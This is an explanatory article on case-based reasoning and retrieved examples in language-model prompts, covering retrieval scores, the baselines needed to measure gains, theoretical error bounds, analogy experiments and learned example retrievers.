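# Case-based reasoning and retrieved examples in language-model prompts: when past cases help

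## Reasoning from past cases, before and after language models

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding a similar one that someone has already solved and reusing its solution. For example, a cook with a good recipe for beef with broccoli, but who has chicken and snow peas in the kitchen, can swap the meat and the vegetable, add a step for skinning the chicken and taste the result. If it is good, the cook saves the new recipe for future use.

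Researchers in artificial intelligence began building programs that work this way in the 1980s. Since about 2021 the method has returned in a new form, in which a search step picks past cases and adds them to the input of a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives). Adding the cases is easy, but it is harder to find out whether they improve the answers. It helps to know first what the older programs did with the cases they found.

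### The four steps

A *case* is a stored record of a past problem and its solution or decision, which is called the *recorded outcome*. The *case base* is the collection of cases that a program searches, and the *target* is the new problem. The standard account, Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), divides the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

To retrieve a case, a program must decide which features of the target matter, collect plausible candidates and choose the best one. The choice of features strongly affects whether the retrieved case helps. Aamodt and Plaza describe a physician who, while seeing a patient, remembers another from two weeks earlier. The memory is useful if the two patients share important symptoms, but not if they share only a hair colour. Two cases have *surface similarity* if they are alike in wording, topic or the objects they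 mention, and *structural similarity* if they are alike in the relations that determine the solution.

Many of the older programs described each case as a list of attributes with values. The common way to score how similar two such cases are is to compute a similarity for each attribute and then take a weighted average (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006, *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*).

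similarity(target, case) = (w1·s1 + w2·s2 + … + wn·sn) / (w1 + w2 + … + wn)

Here s1 is the similarity on the first attribute, w1 is the weight of that attribute, and so on. The program returns the k cases with the highest scores, called the "k nearest neighbours" of the target. The weights usually come from a domain expert or a learning procedure.

The simplest form of reuse is copying. In classification tasks, the program gives the target the same class as the retrieved case, which Aamodt and Plaza call a trivial type of reuse. Most other tasks need *adaptation*, which means changing the old solution to suit the target's differences. CHEF, a menu-planning program of the 1980s, adapted recipes as the cook above did. It replaced beef with chicken and broccoli with snow peas, then added a step for skinning the chicken. A program can also reuse the method that produced the old solution instead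 of the solution itself. To allow this, the case must include a record of the reasoning, including the subgoals, the alternatives considered and the failed attempts.

Revising means testing the proposed solution and repairing it if it fails. The test may be a trial in the real world, an expert's opinion or a simulation. CHEF ran its recipes through an internal model of cooking, generated an explanation of why a dish had missed one of its goals, and added steps to remove the cause. Feedback is often slower than a simulation. The result of a medical treatment can take months to appear, and Aamodt and Plaza would have the program store the case in the meantime and mark it as not yet evaluated.

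The retain step adds the finished episode to the case base. Someone has to decide what to keep and which features to file it under so that a later search will find it. Failures are also worth keeping, since a record of a failed plan can help avoid repeating it. A case-based program learns by accumulating these records, and each new one is available for the next problem.

### Where the method came from, and what held it back

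Case-based reasoning grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory at Yale, particularly his 1982 theory of how one situation reminds people of another. Janet Kolodner, a member of Schank's group, built CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Aamodt and Plaza count it as the first case-based reasoner. A separate line of work began in law, where Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts built programs, including HYPO, that used precedents to construct arguments for both sides of a dispute rather than to reach a single answer.

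Industry took an interest because cases seemed to save engineers from writing rules. The expert systems of the time ran on hand-written rules, and getting those rules from experts was slow and unreliable. Experts who resisted stating rules were often happy to tell war stories, as Leake (1996) puts it in *CBR in Context*, and these stories are more or less cases. At General Dynamics, a rule-based program for choosing and fitting valves on ships proved brittle and hard to maintain. The company built a case-based replacement with about the same amount of labour, five person-years. Aamodt and Plaza report that it handled 20,000 irregular fitting problems between December 1990 and September 1991 at roughly 10% below the earlier cost, saving $240,000.

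Adapting old solutions was difficult because programs did it with rules that somebody had to write, which was the work that cases were supposed to remove. Leake gives an example from radiation therapy, in which the dose needed to destroy a tumour would also harm healthy tissue. A general rule such as "add a step that removes the harmful side effect" applies to any plan but does not help find the step. A specific rule, "rotate the radiation sources", solves the problem at once, but a person who knows radiation therapy has to write it, and a program that handles many tasks may need an enormous number of such rules.

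Many developers gave up on automatic adaptation. Their programs retrieved a case, showed it to the user and left the user to adapt it. Leake calls these "retrieve and propose" systems, and they account for many of the commercial successes of case-based reasoning.

Retrieval also required manual work. *LLsiM* (Lenz, Hoffmann and Bergmann, 2025) still describes the usual similarity measure as one that people define by hand, using deep knowledge of the domain. *EXAR* (Bergmann, Brand and colleagues, 2025) says that case-based reasoning has therefore mostly stayed within well-defined, bounded problems, where engineers can specify the case structure, similarity measure and adaptation knowledge in advance.

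### Examples in a prompt

A language model works from a *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers. In *zero-shot* prompting, the prompt contains the task and the target but no solved cases. In *few-shot* prompting, it also contains a few solved cases, each called an *example* (papers also write "demonstration", "exemplar" or "shot"). If a prompt contains four customer complaints, each with the department that should handle it, and then a fifth complaint without a department, a language model will usually name a department for the fifth. This use of examples is called *in-context learning*. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the model's input.

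An example may contain only an answer or also the steps that lead to it. A *chain of thought* is a series of written steps that come before an answer. A *reasoning model* is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long reasoning, called a *thinking trace*, before it answers. A case that includes either resembles the cases of the older programs that replayed a method, because it records how the answer was reached as well as the answer itself.

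A person can choose the examples from four complaints, but when there are forty thousand on file, a program called a *retriever* ranks the stored cases by their similarity to the target. Two kinds of similarity score are common.

BM25 is a standard keyword-matching score. For each word t of the target, it checks how often the word occurs in a stored case d, and adds up the results:

BM25(target, d) = sum over t of IDF(t) · f(t,d) · (k + 1) / (f(t,d) + k · (1 − b + b · L(d)/L))

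f(t,d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the case d, L(d) is the length of the case, and L is the average length of a case in the case base. IDF(t) is larger when fewer cases contain the word, so "reimbursement" counts for more than "the". The constant k limits how much repeating a word can raise a case's score, and b sets how strongly the score penalises long cases, which would otherwise match more words merely because they are long.

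An *embedding* is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more, that represents a text. A separate model produces it, after training that gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. The retriever then compares two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a1·b1 + a2·b2 + … + an·bn) / (|a| · |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of a1² + a2² + … + an². The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) the sum on top is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

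BM25 and embedding similarity fail on different kinds of text. "The shower goes cold after ten minutes" and "we ran out of hot water" share almost no words, so BM25 scores the match poorly, while a good embedding model places them close together. Exact matching works better for part numbers and error codes. Neither score accounts for which details determine the solution. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies refund requests, including one from a guest whose rented apartment ran out of hot water after about ten minutes of showering. One past case in the tests describes the same stay, except that the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. Any retriever would rank this case highly because it is a *near-duplicate*, a case that differs from the target in only a few details. But the policy excludes problems that the guest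 caused, so the changed detail determines whether the refund is approved.

### The cycle inside a prompt

In the modern form of the method, as Yao and colleagues describe it, a search finds earlier decisions on similar requests, and the prompt includes them along with the written policy. In their tests, the model receives an instruction to apply written criteria, then several past requests, each a short fact sheet followed by its recorded decision, and then the criteria and the fact sheet for the target request. The model returns a decision and a one-sentence reason.

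Retrieval, one of the four steps, remains in a simpler form. The older programs needed an index with a vocabulary of features that someone had designed for the domain, whereas a retriever needs only the texts. In most designs it searches with the target as written, so nobody works out beforehand which features of the target matter. Leake regarded this preliminary work as the crucial difference between case-based reasoning and ordinary information retrieval, so omitting it loses something, even if it makes the engineering far easier.

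The language model now reuses and adapts past cases as it processes the prompt. Given a beef recipe and a request for a chicken dish, it produces a chicken recipe without anyone writing a rule for the substitution. In effect, the model does the adapting that was left to the human user in a "retrieve and propose" system. Bergmann and colleagues note that researchers have applied language models to adaptation more than to any other step of the cycle, which makes sense because that step had long held back the field.

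Adaptation is harder to trace in a language model than in CHEF, where a developer could look up which substitution the program had made and why. A language model given a past case in its prompt may adapt the old solution, copy it unchanged, or ignore it and solve the new problem without it, and the answer alone often does not show which it did.

Language-model systems often omit the revise and retain steps altogether. The model answers, the conversation ends, and nothing is added to the case base. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, complain that most current work uses past cases only as examples in the prompt, and that most systems built on language models discard what they might have learned from a finished task. One exception is the approach in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, where Yin and Leake (2026)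 store each question with the model's response and a note on whether the response was correct, then retrieve the most similar records for the next question. This restores the retain step and a small part of the revise step.

### Solved cases and documents

The "RAG" in that title stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a collection of texts and adding the results to a model's prompt. Most people use the term for retrieving documents, such as manuals, articles or company policies. Retrieving a solved case uses the same method for a different purpose.

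A retrieved document supplies a fact that the model may lack. If a policy gives guests 72 hours to report a fault, the model can apply that rule directly to the target problem. A retrieved case supplies the solution to a different problem. That solution may be correct for the original problem but wrong for the target, so the model has to judge how similar the two problems are. An irrelevant manual page is mostly clutter, but an irrelevant case can mislead the model because it includes an answer in the format the model is about to produce.

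The line between solved cases and other reference text is not always clear. *CBR-RAG* (Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues, 2024) retrieves past cases as context for answering legal questions, and a past judgment can be both a source of law and a solved problem. A useful test is whether the retrieved text contains the same type of answer the model must give. If the model must decide a refund request, a past refund decision meets this test but the refund policy does not.

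### Two baselines

Older case-based programs could usually solve nothing without stored cases, so it was clear that the cases contributed to their answers. A language model can answer without any examples, often correctly, so a score of, say, 79% with retrieved cases is not by itself evidence that the cases contributed.

The obvious remedy is to run the same model on the same targets with no examples. This is necessary, but a gain over zero-shot prompting still has two possible sources. Examples of any sort show the model what an answer should look like: how long, in what format, from which set of labels. Similar examples may in addition carry information about the target. To separate the two, an experimenter needs a second baseline, in which the examples come from the same case base at random. Write Z for accuracy with no examples, R for accuracy with random examples and S for accuracy with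 similar ones. Then

S − Z = (R − Z) + (S − R)

The term R − Z is the effect of having examples at all, and S − R is the effect of choosing them by similarity.

A made-up example shows why retrieved cases need to be compared with both baselines. Suppose that Z is 70%, R is 78% and S is 79%. Comparing S only with Z suggests that retrieval adds nine points, but random examples would have added eight of them. Now suppose that Z is 70%, R is 64% and S is 70%. An experimenter who compares S only with R will correctly report a six-point gain, but the system would do just as well with no cases in the prompt.

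Yin and Leake tested six models on three groups of school-level multiple-choice questions, with and without a retrieved record of an earlier question. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model from late 2024, accuracy on mathematics rose from 78.8% to 90.9%, while accuracy on science went from 91.6% to 91.1%. The large gain in mathematics may have come from the similarity of the retrieved problem or from seeing any earlier exchange. For instance, a worked answer may have shown the model how to lay out its own so that the grading program could read it. Yin and Leake compared only with prompts that contained no retrieved case, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

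For a fair random baseline, the random examples should match the retrieved ones in number and format, and the experimenter should average over several draws, since a single draw can be lucky. The zero-shot prompt needs matching too. If the model gets past cases through a lookup tool, the tool's presence alone might affect its answers. Yao and colleagues control for this with a condition in which the lookup runs and returns nothing. They also use a stricter control similar to random examples, replacing a request's near-duplicates with near-duplicates of a different request under the same policy. This keeps the format and general topic fixed but removes most of the resemblance to the target. With this replacement, the recorded outcomes had a much smaller effect on the decisions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model on which they ran this test.

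## The assumption that similar problems have similar solutions

Choosing examples by similarity makes sense only if the solution to a similar problem tends to help with the target problem. Leake lists the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions as one of two tenets of case-based reasoning. The other is that the same types of problem tend to recur. Either can fail while the other holds. The first fails if a hospital has thousands of records of patients who resemble the next one, but the treatment that worked varied from patient to patient. The second fails when a garage with excellent records on petrol engines gets its first electric car and has nothing similar on file.

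### Two conditions, made measurable

In *When Experience is Wrong*, Leake and Wilson (1999) turned the two tenets into measurable quantities. They call the first "problem-solution regularity" and the second "problem-distribution regularity".

The definitions use two distances. PDist is the distance the program computes between the target and the problem part of a stored case. For a retriever that uses embeddings, it could be 1 minus the cosine similarity. RDist is how far the case actually is from being useful, by whatever standard the evaluator chooses, such as the time needed to adapt the old solution. The program does not have access to RDist, but an evaluator could measure it afterwards by adapting every stored case to the target and timing each attempt.

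For a target p, let N be the set of cases with the smallest PDist, and let U be the set of cases whose RDist is within ε of the best on file. Then

precision(p) = (number of cases in both N and U) / (number of cases in N)

Problem-solution regularity is the average precision over a sequence of targets. Suppose a retriever returns the nearest case for each of ten refund requests, and for seven of them that case is about as useful as any on file. The regularity is then 0.7. The tolerance ε sets how much worse than the best case a retrieved case can be and still count.

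Problem-distribution regularity, a simpler measure, is the share of targets that have at least one stored case at a PDist below some limit δ. If eight of the ten requests have such a case, it is 0.8. It depends only on PDist, so a case base can have a perfect score and still be no help.

Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Case-Base Maintenance* (2001), repeats these definitions and gives a remedy for a low value of each number. If the first is low, the developer should improve the similarity measure or the stored solutions. If the second is low, the case base needs more cases. Either number can also drop without any change to the program. Wilson worked on a program that advised scientists on how to solve large systems of equations quickly. When a scientist buys a new computer, some of the old advice may become obsolete even though the equations are the same.

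### How wrong a nearby case can be

Suppose that the solution is a number, and that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between problems. If a program reuses the answer of a case at distance r without changing it, then

|answer(target) − answer(case)| ≤ L · r

Suppose a courier firm estimates delivery times from past deliveries, and each kilometre between two addresses changes the time by at most 3 minutes. A past delivery to an address 2 km from the new one took 40 minutes, so the new delivery should take between 34 and 46. Another, to an address 1 km away, took 48 minutes, which gives a range of 45 to 51. Both ranges must contain the true time, so it lies between 45 and 46 minutes, although neither past delivery's time falls in that range. *Toward a Probabilistic Formalization of Case-Based Inference* develops this way of using similar cases to constrain an answer and extends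 it to probabilities.

The bound is useful only when r is small, and the number of cases needed to keep r small everywhere grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Suppose each problem has d attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two problems is their largest difference on any one attribute. Cutting each scale into ten equal parts makes 100 cells for two attributes, and if every cell contains a case, every target has a case within 0.1. With d attributes this takes 10^d cases, which is a thousand for three attributes and ten billion for ten. If the cases could be placed exactly where they were needed, 5^d would be enough, but that is still nearly ten million for ten attributes. Halving the distance multiplies the number of cases by 2^d, or 1,024 for ten attributes.

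An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so no case base can cover the whole space. Retrieval still works because real problems occupy a tiny part of it. Guests, for example, complain repeatedly about cold showers, broken heating and noisy neighbours. Because problems recur in this way, Leake and Wilson measure this property, problem-distribution regularity, on the actual sequence of target problems. Wilson contrasts this with the usual analyses of what a case base can solve, which assume that problems are equally likely to fall anywhere in the space. However, coverage is uneven. A common complaint has a close match in the case base, but an unusual one, for which a precedent would be most useful, may have none.

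### Yes-or-no answers

The distance bound assumes that answers change gradually, but yes-or-no decisions change abruptly. If a policy gives guests 72 hours to report a fault, a refund request succeeds when the report comes after 71 hours and fails when it comes after 73. With approval scored as 1 and refusal as 0, the answer changes by 1 over two hours, so L must be at least 0.5 per hour. For reports a minute before and a minute after the deadline, L must be at least 30 per hour. The gap between the reports can be arbitrarily small, so no finite L works and the bound places no limit on how much the answers can differ.

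A past case within distance r of a target is still guaranteed to have the same answer if the target is more than r from the boundary between yes and no, because both are then on the same side. Only for targets within r of the boundary can such a case give the wrong answer. If the deadline is 72 hours, reports arrive evenly over the first 200 hours, and each has a past case within 5 hours of it, the targets at risk are those between 67 and 77 hours, or 5% of reports. Adding cases narrows this range but does not eliminate it. Unfortunately, these are also the reports for which a clerk would most want a precedent, since the decision is obvious when a report is three weeks late.

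### What unlimited cases would achieve

Recorded decisions are also noisy. Two clerks may decide the same request differently, or the file may omit a detail that mattered. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out how well a program can do with such records if it copies the answer of the nearest case.

Let R be the error rate of the best possible rule, one that knows how likely each answer is for every description and always picks the likelier. With two possible answers, and as the number of cases grows without limit, the error rate of copying settles somewhere between R and

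2R(1 − R)

For R = 0.1 the upper limit is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Suppose that clerks approve 90% of the requests that fit a certain description. The best rule approves them all and is wrong 10% of the time. With enough cases on file, the nearest one has practically the same description as the target, so it also had a 90% chance of approval, independent of the target's outcome. Copying fails whenever the two outcomes differ, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This error rate is eight points higher than the best rule's because copying relies on a single noisy record.

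The full 18% applies only if every description is equally uncertain. If 80% of the requests are clear-cut and the other 20% are coin tosses, the best rule and copying both err on 10% of all requests. Voting also reduces the error: in the 90:10 example, the majority answer of the three nearest cases is wrong 12.2% of the time. With more neighbours the error approaches R, provided that they all remain close to the target.

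Cover and Hart's proof required some conditions on how problems and answers are distributed. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the same bound holds for every distribution. So even the crude method of copying the nearest case's answer has, in the long run, at most twice the error of the best rule.

However, the error may need a very large number of cases to get close to its limit. The coverage arithmetic applies here too, and the error approaches its limit more slowly when problems have many features. *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier* (Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh) analyses this slowdown. R also depends on what the records contain. If the files don't record who caused a fault, requests that look identical will have different outcomes for no visible reason. R is then high, and collecting more cases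 of the same kind will not lower it.

### True on average

The assumption that a problem with similar features will have the same solution can be wrong in a particular instance, but Faltings (1997) proved in *Probabilistic indexing for case-based prediction* that it is correct on average, whatever the probability distributions. This result does not depend on an unlimited supply of cases.

A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose half of all refund requests concern heating and half concern noise, and clerks approve 90% of the heating requests and 30% of the noise requests, or 60% overall. A past case drawn at random has the same outcome as the target with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the past case comes from the target's own group, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for heating and 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 for noise. The average is 0.70, which is 18 percentage points higher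 than with a random case.

In general, let q be the approval rate in the target's group. The average gain from matching is twice the variance of q across groups:

average gain = 2 · Var(q)

A variance cannot be negative, so matching on a feature never lowers agreement on average. If the feature has nothing to do with the decision, q is the same in every group and the gain is zero. Matching can still lower agreement within a single group. If clerks approve 40% of the requests in one group and 30% overall, a case from that group agrees with a target in the group 52% of the time, while a random case agrees 54% of the time.

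This result is only partly reassuring. The gain is measured against a random case, for a program that can only copy, so it corresponds to S − R in the comparison of baselines above. It does not show whether a language model that could have answered unaided does better with the case in its prompt. The average also assumes that the targets come from the same stream as the stored cases, which is untrue if, say, a company sends only its disputed requests to the system. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues say the result holds for "simple scenarios", and base the wider claim on experience in many practical domains.

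### Surface and structure

All of this takes the description of a problem as given, but a description in words has many features that don't affect the solution. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), which explains how people understand analogies, separates the features that matter from the rest. An analogy carries over the relations between objects but not the attributes of the objects themselves. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, the electron corresponds to a planet because both orbit something much heavier, and the planet's size and weather are irrelevant.

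In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether people can use a case that shares only such relations with the target. Their target problem was much like the radiation-therapy example above. Rays strong enough to destroy a stomach tumour would also destroy healthy tissue, and weaker rays would not affect the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour.

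Before they saw the puzzle, some of the students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general divides the army into small groups, which arrive along different roads at the same time. Other students read a story with the same fortress and roads, but there the general has to stage a parade that impresses a dictator. He again sends small groups down different roads, and the paragraph describing this is identical except for its ending. The problem is different, though, because there is nothing to overcome or protect. A third set of students read no story.

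| What the students read first | Proposed rays from several directions | Gave the complete solution |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the fortress | 76% | 57% |
| Parade at the fortress | 49% | 31% |
| No story | 8% | 8% |

Neither story mentions medicine, so on the surface both are about equally unlike the target. They also contain nearly the same solution. The 27-point gap between them therefore comes mainly from the problem, which in the attack story has the same structure as the tumour puzzle. The parade story still raised the figure from 8% to 49%, so a case can help by showing people a solution even when it solved a quite different problem.

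The stories also narrowed the range of solutions people proposed. Students who were given no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions other than the several-rays one, while those who had read about the attack proposed 1.17. About 28% of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of the other group. This narrowing is a disadvantage if the retrieved case is the wrong one.

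In this experiment, the students given a story knew that it might contain a hint. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak did not tell students this, and far fewer found the solution, although they had read the same story minutes earlier. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe this as a general pattern in which people seldom use an earlier problem unprompted when it comes from a different field and looks different. People find the comparison easy once somebody points out the earlier problem. They seem to recall problems by surface similarity, even though they can reason about shared structure.

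According to Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, researchers in case-based reasoning met this finding with scepticism and even shock, since many of them had assumed that people organise their memories by abstract principles. One response was a model called MAC/FAC, which searches in two stages. The first selects cases that look similar, ignoring their structure, and the second uses more computation to compare the relations within them. BM25 and embedding similarity resemble the first stage. They can find other cases about cold showers, but would be unlikely to retrieve a story about a fortress for a doctor treating a tumour.

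### Retrieving the case that is easiest to adapt

To minimize adaptation effort, a program could search for the case that is easiest to adapt and ignore overall similarity. Smyth and Keane built such a program, Déjà Vu, which they describe in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*. It writes control software for the vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill, by adapting software from earlier tasks.

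Each of its adaptation rules describes the change it can make, such as turning a one-speed movement into a two-speed one. During retrieval, the program checks which differences between a case and the target its rules can handle. It discards any case with a difference that no rule covers, then ranks the rest by the estimated work of adapting them. For example, the target might be to move a loaded vehicle at two speeds, while a stored case moves an empty one at a single speed. Rules exist for both changes, but a faster vehicle uses more power and might run out of it, and a loaded one must carry its platform at a height that suits the coil. The estimate therefore includes the work of repairing these side effects.

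Smyth and Keane compared this with an ordinary similarity score on 45 target problems. In a case base of 45 cases from a single plant, the most similar case was also the easiest to adapt for 70% of the targets. In a case base of 120 cases from eight plants, the figure was 12%. The similarity score favoured cases that mentioned the same vehicles and loading bays as the target, even though a case from another plant was often easier to adapt. These percentages are in effect Leake and Wilson's problem-solution regularity, with adaptation effort as RDist and no tolerance, so regularity was much lower in the larger, more varied case base.

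Déjà Vu's own method found the easiest case to adapt every time, but it ranks cases with the same adaptation knowledge that determines which one is easiest. The saving in time is better evidence. With 100 cases, the method took a mean of 2.07 seconds to retrieve and adapt a solution, compared with 6.22 seconds for ordinary similarity. Smyth and Keane concede that a developer could improve the similarity score by adjusting its weights. They reply that this would only add indirectly the knowledge that their method uses openly, and that it would take trial and error.

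The method does not carry over directly to language models, because they have no list of adaptation rules for a retriever to consult. The closest equivalent of a low RDist is a correct answer from the model when the case is in its prompt, and the only sure way to check for that is to run the model.

### A near-duplicate with a different answer

Whether a stored case is useful depends on what one means by useful, as two geometry problems show. Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found the pair while removing near-copies of test questions from the case base for *ThinkRetrieve*, a study of worked examples for reasoning models. In both problems, a square and a regular heptagon (a seven-sided figure) lie in the same plane and share the side AD. The test question asks for the angle BAC, while the stored problem, in almost the same wording, asks for the *exterior* angle BAC. The two problems have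 a cosine similarity of 0.956.

The answers depend on how one reads the figure. Take B as the corner of the square next to A, C as the corner of the heptagon next to A, and the square as lying inside the heptagon, which is the arrangement that fits the recorded answer to the target. Each angle of a regular heptagon is

(7 − 2) · 180° / 7 = 900/7° ≈ 128.57°

The square takes up 90° of this at A, which leaves

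BAC = 900/7° − 90° = 270/7° ≈ 38.57°

Read the exterior angle as what remains of a straight line, and the answer to the stored problem is

180° − 270/7° = 990/7° ≈ 141.43°

Drawing the square outside the heptagon and measuring the gap between the two figures gives the same number, since 360° − 90° − 900/7° is also 990/7°.

The two problems differ by one word and are only 0.044 apart in cosine distance, yet a program that copies the stored answer is wrong by about 103°. The distance bound holds here only if L is at least 2,338° per unit of distance. That would allow an error of 234° for a case at distance 0.1, so the bound is too loose to be useful for this pair.

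Yet this case is very useful, because its solution contains the angle of the heptagon and the position of the square, and the only adaptation it needs is to subtract the answer from 180°. A reader who misses the word "exterior" will skip that step and be confident in a wrong answer. The case is far from the target if RDist is the difference between the two answers, but very close if RDist is the work of adapting one solution to the other.

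## How the cases are chosen

Similarity takes little computation, but it only roughly predicts whether a case will help the model. Since 2021, researchers have looked for scores that predict this better and take only slightly more computation.

### From the case base to the prompt

An engineer embeds every stored case once, before any target arrives, and saves the results in an index. When a target comes in, the program embeds only the target, then copies the k most similar cases into the prompt ahead of it. The engineer has to choose the embedding model, the value of k and the order of the cases in the prompt.

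Most methods embed only the problem part of each stored case and compare it with the target problem, because the target has no answer yet. *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that searches with the model's reasoning instead of the target's wording. The model first reasons about the target without examples, and the program retrieves the cases most similar to that reasoning. The model then answers again with these cases in its prompt, and its new reasoning becomes the next search query. After several rounds, the program takes the most common answer.

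### Nearest neighbours for GPT-3

Early users of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, commonly chose their examples at random. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) showed how much accuracy depended on the choice. When GPT-3 judged whether sentences were positive or negative, its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of examples. On 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection, it answered 46% correctly when given the ten nearest stored questions as examples and 31% when given the ten farthest.

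The paper's full method is the plain procedure above, with embeddings from RoBERTa, a text-encoding model. On the full Natural Questions test, accuracy rose 13 percentage points, from 28.6% with 64 random examples to 41.6% with 64 similar ones. The abstract reports this as a gain of 45.5%, which is relative to the lower score. On a task that involves writing sentences to describe a table, a score of overlap with human-written sentences rose from 28.4 to 40.3. Both gains are over random examples, so they correspond to S − R. The main comparisons have no zero-shot score for GPT-3, so the effect of having any examples is unknown.

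GPT-3 did more than copy answers from the retrieved cases, since giving each question the answer of its nearest neighbour was right only 24% of the time. Some of the retrieved cases did contain the answer, though. When asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, GPT-3 answered "Athens" with random examples, but correctly answered "Olympia" when the retrieved examples included one about the statue of Zeus at Olympia. Retrieved cases can therefore supply facts, as documents do, which may partly explain why accuracy kept rising as Liu and colleagues enlarged the case base from 1,000 questions to 70,000, while accuracy with random examples hardly changed.

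The choice of embedding model also mattered. On a set of trivia questions, similar examples did slightly worse than random ones (57.5% against 59.2%) when the embeddings came from ordinary RoBERTa. They did better (62.4%) when RoBERTa had been further trained to judge how two sentences relate in meaning. The same training slightly lowered accuracy on film reviews, where two sentences can be about the same thing but express opposite opinions.

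The number and order of the examples had smaller effects. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which left room for 64 short questions with their answers but only two tables. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose as the number of examples increased from 5 to 64, for both random and similar examples, and similar examples did better at every number tested. Accuracy was 41.6% with the most similar example first and 42.8% with it last, just before the target. Three random orders fell in between. On two other question sets, accuracy was slightly higher with the most similar example first. Putting it last has since become common practice, but the evidence for it here is a gain of about one point on Natural Questions.

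### Training a retriever on the model's own answers

Running the model with every stored case to see which ones help is too slow to do for each target. But an engineer can do some of this testing in advance, using stored cases as targets, because their answers are already recorded. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) did this in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* and trained a retriever to predict the results.

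They take a stored case with problem x and answer y, and treat x as if it were a new target. BM25 finds 50 other cases whose answers resemble y. A language model then reads each candidate e together with x, and the candidate's score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

score(e) = P(y | e, x)

The five highest-scoring candidates become positives and the five lowest become negatives. BM25 rated all 50 as similar, so the retriever has to learn a distinction that keyword matching misses.

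The retriever consists of two copies of BERT, a small text encoder, which the training then adjusts separately. One embeds the target and the other embeds a stored case, including its answer. The similarity sim(x, e) is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, as in the top line of the cosine formula. Training minimises a contrastive loss, which is low when the positive case e⁺ has a much higher similarity to x than the negatives e₁⁻, e₂⁻ and so on:

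loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / ( exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, eⱼ⁻)) ) ]

Suppose the positive has a similarity of 2 and two negatives have similarities of 1 and 0. The fraction is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the positive's similarity to 3, the fraction rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. In practice there are many more negatives, because the program processes cases in batches and reuses the positives and negatives of the other cases in the batch as extra negatives. After training, retrieval uses only the two small encoders, not the language model.

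Rubin and colleagues tested this on three tasks that turn a request in English into a formal representation, such as a nested command for "call Zoey's wife". They used GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and the program added as many examples to the prompt as would fit. The figures are percentages of correct outputs.

| How the examples were chosen | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
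| At random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Retriever trained on overlap between answers | 25.7 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Retriever trained on the model's probabilities | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Ranked by the model with the correct answer known | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

BM25 alone provides most of the improvement over random examples. The new retriever adds 5.9, 7.2 and 2.9 points over the best competitor. On two of the tasks, that competitor is the retriever trained on overlapping answers, which comes from an earlier system for case-based reasoning. The bottom row scores candidates with the target's own answer, so it is not a usable method, but it shows that better selection could still improve results by 19 points on SMCalFlow.

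The retriever also worked for models that weren't used to train it. On BREAK, GPT-3 reached 20.1% with cases chosen by BM25 and 25.3% with cases chosen by the retriever trained with GPT-Neo. A smaller model can therefore do the scoring for a larger one.

One of the targets in BREAK was "Give the code of the airport with the least flights." The retriever trained on overlapping answers ranked "What destination has the fewest number of flights?" highest. The one trained on probabilities chose "What is the code of the city with the most students?", which is not about air travel but needs the same steps: list the places, count something for each, find the extreme and return its code. GPT-Neo got the target right with the examples from the retriever trained on probabilities and wrong with those from the other. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows how retrieval by structural similarity should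 work.

### Choosing a set

Ranking each case separately can fill the prompt with near-copies. If a company has thirty almost identical complaints about cold showers on file, the eight nearest to a new complaint may help the model no more than one of them would.

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, tested whether a model can combine what different examples show, using word problems that needed both addition and multiplication. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved 50.3% of them with worked examples of addition only, 50.1% with multiplication only and 52.0% with a mixture. The gain is small, but no example in the mixture used both operations.

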